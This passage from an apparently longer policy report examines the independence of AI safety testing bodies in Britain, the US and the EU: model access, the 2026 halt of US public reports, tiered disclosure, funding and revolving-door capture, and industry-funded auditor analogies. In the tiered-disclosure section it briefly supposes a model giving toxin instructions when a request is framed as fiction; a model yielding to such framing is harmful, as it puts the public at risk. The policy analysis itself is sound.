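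The informal reporting line to the White House is harder to defend. Outsiders can't tell whether White House officials use it to choose broad subjects, select individual models or review findings before anyone else sees them. German law requires the economics ministry to publish any general instructions it gives the competition authority about its decisions. The White House could adopt the same rule for the centre, with an exception for instructions that would reveal a security weakness. It would still be able to set the centre's priorities.

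## Access to models and freedom to publish results

An AI safety body that chooses its own tests still depends on others for access to models and permission to publish results. In June 2026 the White House stopped the US centre's public reports, and in September it asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. The evidence in this section is all about AI bodies and comes from official letters, one lawsuit and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

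### From a model to a public finding

A finding about an unreleased model usually has to pass through five steps before the public sees it.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company gives testers the model | The company; its home government, through requests or export controls |
| Testing | Testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The body's managers or parent department; the company, if it limits or withdraws access |
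| Company review | The company checks the results for errors and trade secrets | The company, as far as its agreement with the body allows |
| Government review | Officials look for details that would help attackers | The parent department, security agencies or the head of government's office |
| Publication | The body releases a report | The body's head, and anyone who can give the head orders |

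Any one of these people can keep a finding from the public, so protecting a body from only one of them may achieve little. The early steps are also the hardest for outsiders to check. If a minister withholds a finished report, the testers still know what it said and may tell a legislator or a journalist, but they have no finding to leak if a company never gives them the model.

### Access by consent

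Companies currently give testers access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at American government agencies. The agreement can limit what testers say afterwards. Because access covers only one release, a body that publishes a harsh report must soon ask the same company for access to its next model. Nobody has shown that a tester softened a report for this reason, but such pressure would be hard to detect.

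The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. More independence from ministers would not help, because a company such as OpenAI could still refuse to show the institute a model.

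On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House, which has no authority over the institute, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with it until US agencies had finished their own tests. According to the account relayed by Sina Finance (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A senior American official, speaking anonymously, said that the White House wanted to review models before allies received them and to take steps to secure American systems. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

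The request meant the companies had to either turn away the British testers or risk angering the White House. It may not have been the only obstacle. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, but that is also the gap between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have started earlier.

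The security reason is plausible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes more dangerous as more people have access to it. But delaying access can do as much damage as refusing it. If British testers have to wait until the American tests end, and the company then launches its model immediately, they have no time before the launch to find flaws that the Americans missed.

The US government can also compel companies to restrict access to their models. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Similar controls could keep a model from British testers even if British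 law required the company to share it.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making access harder to withdraw. Companies would sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding for testing to access to their models, including models they use only internally. Testers would not need to ask for access again before each release, although companies would still have to agree to sign.

### Compulsory access in the EU

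The European Commission can fine a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model, so its AI Office does not need the company's goodwill. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the company is obeying the law, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request source code and access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start using these powers in August 2026.

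The powers are less certain before a model's launch. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could therefore dispute a demand for access to an unreleased model. The British institute's voluntary access is most useful at this stage.

Compulsory access doesn't guarantee published findings either. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to publish its evaluations, and officials must protect trade secrets, so the Commission decides what to publish.

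### The halt to American reports

On 1 May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Its public evaluations stopped about five weeks later. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials.

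The reported reason was national security. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The officials expected the centre to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

President Trump had signed the order on 2 June. It created a second route for testing, in which companies may give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before wider release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

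The new route involves more secrecy than the old one. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, notes that the order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. That could affect safety as well as public knowledge, because developers can't fix flaws they don't know about. The Arms Control Association says the reviews are meant to allow timely repair, which would require the NSA to tell developers at least part of what it finds.

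Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role, but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Budd's example is some evidence that the security concern was genuine. If the White House had only wanted to protect American companies from embarrassment, it could have stopped reports on their models and let the centre keep publishing reports on Chinese ones. The length of the halt is harder to explain. The White House finished its new testing framework around 1 August, but in November ABC News reported that the centre had still not resumed publication. The centre has continued to issue guidance on how to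 test models, but readers can't learn from it whether a particular model is safe.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) says she gave the department until 6 November to respond. Her complaint concerned the whole department, not just its AI centre.

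### The dispute over the testing framework

The White House also kept the rules of the new testing system secret. The framework is voluntary, and the order behind it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In practice, officials may have more control. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

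On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it argued that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

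The government's first response was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse;
- the identity of the "trusted partners" in the framework;
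- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the three exemptions the government claimed for it, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within or between agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

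Secrecy is harder to justify for these documents than for test results. A detailed result might help an attacker, but the legal basis for a testing programme is unlikely to. Withholding the text of the framework is easier to defend, since it might reveal which abilities the government can't yet measure. But the exemption for agency communications would be a poor fit if officials have given the same text to AI companies.

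The office that refused the request also reportedly asked companies to withhold models from Britain, and its director helped order the halt in June. One part of the White House therefore influenced which allies could test a model, whether American testers could publish, and whether outsiders could read the rules.

### What a "safe" verdict is worth: an illustration

Political or commercial pressure on a tester makes its favorable results less informative, even when the tester resists the pressure.

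Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw and that tests detect every one. An honest tester calls 80 models safe and 20 unsafe, so its "safe" verdict leaves no risk of a flaw. Now suppose that pressure turns half of the bad results into "safe". The tester calls 90 models safe, and 10 of them are flawed:

*risk behind a "safe" verdict = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%*

Readers who can't tell which tester issued a verdict must discount the verdicts of both. If they think the two are equally likely, the risk that a model judged "safe" has a flaw is 0.05/0.85, or about 6 per cent. A hospital that accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent would then reject the model, even if the tester was honest and the model had no flaw.

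An honest tester whose methods missed half of all flaws would also leave a risk of 11 per cent. More money and better methods could fix that problem, but they would not stop someone from changing the results.

In this example, the pressure gives no reason to doubt an "unsafe" verdict, because it only ever hides flaws. Real pressure can also favor an "unsafe" verdict. For instance, a government that wants to discourage the use of Chinese models might welcome a harsh report on one.

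Withholding a verdict affects readers differently from publishing a false one. If a body publishes nothing, readers go back to assuming a 20 per cent risk for every model. If officials block only the bad reports, a missing report becomes a warning, but only to readers who know that the body tested the model. A body could help readers notice missing reports by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even when it has to withhold the results.

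### Dangerous findings and tiered disclosure

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a while. A report that explained how a model broke into a water company's control system would help criminals do the same, and even a brief summary could reveal which model to use. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

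One proposal is tiered disclosure, which would divide each evaluation into unclassified ratings, findings that only the company sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Suppose testers find that a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin when the user phrases the request as fiction. The public would learn that the model had failed a test of its biological safeguards. The company would receive the prompts that got past those safeguards, and officials with security clearance would see the instructions themselves.

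Nguyen and colleagues want the tiers in place from the first day, because national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody has defined their limits. The American halt fits that warning. Officials reportedly stopped all the centre's public reports on models, although a rating with no technical detail would have helped attackers much less than a full report.

Tiers also need rules about timing. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI safety body could likewise delay publishing a bad rating while the company repaired its safeguards. A delay works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies. A public warning about such a model would help attackers choose one, but hospitals and utilities would also learn what they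 need to defend against.

The most difficult choice is who assigns findings to each tier. If officials who want a model released can classify its bad rating, they can use tiered disclosure to hide that rating while appearing to follow the rules. A legislative committee or inspector general with security clearance could compare the public ratings with the classified results and report any mismatch. Readers would then have more reason to trust a "safe" rating without seeing the dangerous details.

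## Budgets, staff and the risk of capture in public bodies

Rules that protect officials from removal and bar ministers from instructing them do little to stop AI companies from influencing the people who test or regulate those companies. Most of the evidence on how companies gain such influence is about American regulators of patents, securities and medicines. The evidence on the AI institutes consists of budget figures, staff biographies and press reports, which can't show whether company influence has changed a finding.

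### Four routes to capture

Modern theories of capture usually start with a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, in which he described the state as a "potential resource or threat to every industry" (quoted in *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*). Stigler argued that industries tend to get the regulation they want because each company has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. Suppose that each year a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $100 million and save each of 100 million people $10. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost, but a company might spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to save $10.

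Groups other than AI companies also have a lot at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists some whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. If one of these groups captured an AI regulator, it would probably push for rules that were too strict.

The second route to capture is companies' control of information. Companies do not tell researchers at the British institute how the leading models are trained and built, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A company can therefore steer a test by choosing what to explain, even if everything it says is true. Outside research is only a partial remedy, because companies employ or fund many of the researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a paper calling for science-based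 AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. A new industry may also gain political power while officials are still learning how to regulate it, an argument by Steven Callander that Wallsten (2026) cites in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*.

Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without anyone offering them anything. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal railroad commission. He predicted that as the commission grew older, it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that it is evidence only of what one lawyer expected.

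The last route is job prospects. An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, models the hoped-for job as a stock option. If the official would receive a share *α* of the company's value *V* and give up government pay worth *K*, the chance to move is worth:

*max(αV − K, 0)*

The option to move to a company is never worth less than zero, because the official can always stay in government. Suppose *K*, the value of what the official gives up by leaving, is $2 million, and the stake in the company is also sure to be worth $2 million, so moving brings no gain. A lenient decision then lets the company take a gamble that makes the stake worth either $4 million or nothing, with equal odds. The official would move only if the gamble succeeded, so the average gain rises to $1 million, although the company is worth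 no more on average. This model fits AI companies that pay staff partly in shares, but it describes an incentive and does not show how many officials act on it.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily. In their view, anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
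3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for this, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This rules out inferring a policy's purpose from who gained by it, as Stigler did. Nearly every policy makes somebody richer, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. For example, large American firms stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the rule because the cost of complying kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law.

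They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were abolished or the agency replaced. Evidence of some capture is therefore not enough to justify closing a regulator.

The US centre stopped publishing reports in June 2026, but it would be hard to prove capture under this standard. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the aims that Congress writes into statutes, but the centre had no statute when the halt began. The halt deprived the public of information about AI models, although officials gave a security reason for it. The third step is the weakest, because no published evidence shows that companies asked for the halt. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more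 money and support, according to ABC News.

Research on capture in AI policy is at an early stage. In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 information management. These figures reflect the experts' concerns and do not measure how often capture occurs.

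Later studies examine particular routes to capture. *Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), argues that companies use the idea of AI safety to resist oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings, looking for assumptions about AI that serve the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid change and companies' better information and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. These studies make capture plausible, but none traces a decision by an AI institute to company pressure.

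### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence that job prospects can bias officials comes from the US patent office, where many of the examiners who decide applications later join the law firms that file them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

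The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann also allowed for some examiners being more generous than others and some firms filing better applications. They found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

The examiners who left were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by 6.2 to 11 per cent, as if they were trying to please several possible employers. Merely liking one firm and later joining it for that reason would not easily explain this. They also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The bias was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited those granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often,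 which suggests that the bias also lowered patent quality. These findings do not prove that anyone made a deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

### Securities lawyers who became tougher

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, showed almost the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later left for private law firms.

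The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages in cases where damages were collected, but did not differ on the other two measures. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence were tougher on all three. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This may be because lawyers who want to be hired for their expertise have a reason to display it while at the SEC.

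On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that former employees contacted SEC staff long before investigations reached that stage.

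### What could reconcile the two findings

Wanting a job in the private sector could make a patent examiner more lenient but an SEC lawyer tougher. The examiner rules on applications from a possible future employer, and a generous decision attracts little attention. The lawyer argues in public against skilled opponents, who can see how good the lawyer is.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied a US rule that bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on an employer's behalf for one year after they leave. The rule applies only above a basic salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Using payroll records for 22 million federal employees, they found salaries bunched just below the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 per cent of staff at those agencies gave up pay to stay under it, losing an average of $6,400 a year.

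The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and the bunching appeared there only after the exemption ended. Once the rule applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now had worse job prospects outside the agency, became more active in enforcement. So lawyers who hope for private jobs may start fewer cases but fight hard in those that reach court. Neither study tests whether lawyers do both, and the two studies cover different years.

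Few companies build advanced AI models, so a tester, like a patent examiner, may well be judging a future employer. But AI companies also need people who can find flaws, so a tester can impress them by finding many. The risk of leniency is greater when testers choose what to test and write the public report, because a harsh decision there embarrasses the company without showing much extra skill.

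### Ways to pay for a public body

How a body gets its money decides who can threaten it and when.

| Source of money | Advantage | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Elected politicians review the spending every year | Politicians, who can cut the budget soon after an unwelcome finding |
| Multi-year plan | The body can plan research and offer longer jobs | Ministers, when they revise or renew the plan |
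| Compulsory company fees | Income can grow with the workload | Companies, when the government renegotiates the fees |
| Endowment | Nobody can cut the money | Whoever chooses the trustees |

Researchers have tested the effects of fees most closely in American drug review. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new medicines. A company owes the application fee, now more than $4 million, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving it. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human medicines. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets with the industry, including review deadlines.

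The fees made drug reviews much faster. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after.

The deadlines may have done some harm. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs it approved at other times. This estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare, and FDA officials disputed some of the data. But a larger study by Carpenter and others in 2012 also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. If that is right,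 the harm came from a condition attached to the fees, not from companies paying for favourable decisions. An AI regulator could charge similar fees without promising to finish a safety review by a fixed date.

A body with an endowment does not have to rely on annual budgets or fees. Wallsten proposes an endowment for a research institute on AI governance with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. If the institute spent 4 per cent of the endowment annually, the endowment would have to be $300 million. The institute would not test models, which costs far more. At the same rate, a testing body that spent £60 million a year would need an endowment of £1.5 billion.

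### Money and pay at the AI institutes

The British institute has much more funding than the American centre, and for a longer period. Its parent department, DSIT, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The US centre gets $10 million a year.

DSIT describes the figures in the British plan as a guide and says it may move money away from work that isn't delivering the expected outcomes. Even if the budget stays flat at £60 million, inflation of 2 per cent a year would make it worth about 6 per cent less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

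Even so, the AI Security Institute can do far more of its own work than the US centre. It reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. If an American tester cost $250,000 a year including overheads, which is only a guess, the US centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. A body that small has to rely more on what companies tell it, so a low budget can increase company influence even when no company funds it.

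Neither government can match what AI companies pay. The Star reports that staff at the British institute, apart from its senior leaders, earn at most £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. People who give up that much money probably care about the work, which may protect them from company influence. But some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and the best-paid jobs for their skills are at the companies whose models they test.

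### People who change sides

At least three of the five leaders named on the British institute's website had ties to leading AI companies. Jade Leung, who was still chief technology officer when the page was written, had led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, recounts in *Why I joined AISI* having led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

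The American institute had similar links. Paul Christiano, its first head of AI safety, had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government. No one seems to have published what share of either body's staff has made such moves.

Evidence on hiring from industry is mixed. In a small sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private firms and other SEC lawyers. Charles-Cadogan cites a 2023 study of European bank supervision that linked former finance executives on supervisory boards to faster bank growth and lower regulatory capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. For AI institutes, a ban on hiring from companies would also exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models.

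Cooling-off rules, which restrict former officials for a period after they leave, are a milder remedy. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the American ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent, while abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent. These effects are small partly because officials can escape the ban by keeping their salaries under the threshold. The ban also covers only contact with the former agency, so a former tester could still join a company and advise it privately on how the agency works. For AI bodies, a rule based on which models someone had tested would make more sense than one based on salary.

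Two recent British cases show how hard such conflicts are to manage. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's 2025 AI action plan, took a job at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public research agency that licenses Anthropic's products. A government department had approved controls to keep the roles apart, but they broke down within five days of coming before Parliament, and he resigned as chair, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme and lent them straight back to their old job at DSIT. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* calls this a potential loophole in the rules on former officials.

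### Whether politicians restrain companies or help them

Protecting a public body from politicians can make it a more attractive target for capture. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort) shows in a formal model that independence steadies policy between elections but raises the cost of preventing capture. One reason may be that a friendly regulator is worth more to a company the longer they stay in office. At $10 million a year, a regulator whom a new minister will replace in two years is worth $20 million, while one who has seven years left and is protected from dismissal is worth $70 million.

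Some empirical evidence supports this concern. In an experiment reported in *Regulatory independence may limit electoral holdup but entrench capture*, Schram and Ule (2024) found that independence can entrench capture when policymakers' aims match those of the regulated companies' owners. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found the strongest response to outside jobs at agencies with little supervision by elected officials. These agencies could, for instance, issue rules without White House review and manage their own budgets. But they also dealt with industries that pay well and lobby heavily, so limited supervision may not be the cause.

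Politicians can counter the companies' influence only if they want to. The British and American governments both want AI investment, and the Trump administration has asked AI companies to police themselves. A minister who shares the companies' aims is more likely to pass on their complaints than to resist them, so insulating the body from ministers would probably reduce company influence. Under a government that distrusted the industry, the same insulation could prevent ministers from correcting a head who was lenient with the companies.

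Lawmakers can't know which kind of government will come next, so a body protected from ministers needs other checks on its dealings with companies. A legislative committee with no power to dismiss anyone could question the body's head about tests that staff proposed and managers rejected. The body could also publish where its departing testers go to work and which companies' models they had tested. Researchers could then use these records to look for the kind of bias that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners.

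## Oversight bodies that industry pays for

A private tester may depend on AI companies for its whole income, while the companies can influence a public tester only indirectly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own, and other proposals would have AI companies pay for outside auditors. None of these bodies seems to be operating yet, so the evidence comes from other industries. The best evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India.

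### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most choose and pay a private auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper. The state's pollution regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

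Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. For two years, about half of these factories, selected at random, followed new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
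2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

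The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

The engineers also took readings at some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent.

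Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

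The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator usually threatened to close it or had its electricity cut off, but it rarely did either for small violations. Honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. Auditors under the new rules reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time for every factory in the group, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

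The experiment shows that the reform did more than attract honest audit firms. Firms that audited factories under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. An auditor gains from a false report if:

*R + S > pL*

Here *R* is the future business the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, *S* is any secret payment from the factory, *p* is the chance that a lie is caught, and *L* is what the auditor loses if it is. Suppose that *R* is 100, *L* is 300 and repeat visits make *p* 20 per cent. The expected penalty for lying is 60, which is less than *R*, so an auditor whom the factory can dismiss will still lie. Random assignment and a fixed fee reduce *R* to zero, so the factory has to secretly pay more than 60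 for a false report. Without repeat visits, however, *p* is close to zero and a very small payment is enough.

The experiment did not test an industry-funded pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Its results support stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, but a pool that depends on companies' goodwill might work less well. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

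### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies and banks that issued bonds usually paid an agency to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky American mortgages, and those securities then lost much of their value. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

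Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that commercial interests distorted credit ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans sold in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

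Neither study randomly changed who paid, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. They are still useful because credit rating, unlike pollution auditing, was dominated by a few large, well-known firms. In theory, such firms have more reason to be accurate because a scandal would harm them more. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. The market for testing advanced AI models may be just as concentrated, since few organisations have the skills to do it.

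### How FINRA works

Hassabis and others have used FINRA as their model for an AI body. FINRA (2026) describes itself as a not-for-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them, and enforces its own rules and federal securities laws. The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. Members fund FINRA mainly through fees, which depend partly on their revenue, staff numbers and trading.

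FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar individuals from the industry. Expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business because membership is compulsory. Firms and individuals can appeal to a panel within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Ten seats are for the industry, one is for the chief executive, and 11 to 14 are for public members. Brokerage firms elect some of the industry members, and each firm votes only for candidates in its own size category.

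The public majority stems from a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly and that Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over the organization. The SEC's order required the organization to have strong public and non-industry representation in its governance.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The board would have 13 to 20 members, and industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two. Industry members could also hold a majority on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. Board members could serve for nine years in a row instead of six.

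FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also says that professional staff control enforcement decisions, that its members take no part in judging cases, and that the SEC would still supervise it. These are good reasons to expect little effect on individual cases. But the board also influences which rules FINRA proposes and who runs it, and after the Nasdaq sale FINRA still oversees the firms that fund it.

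In some versions the industry would not have a majority of votes. A board of 14 could have seven industry members, six public members and the chief executive, who could block the industry members by voting with the public members to tie the vote. On a board of 13, the industry's seven votes would be a majority.

### The AI proposals of 2026

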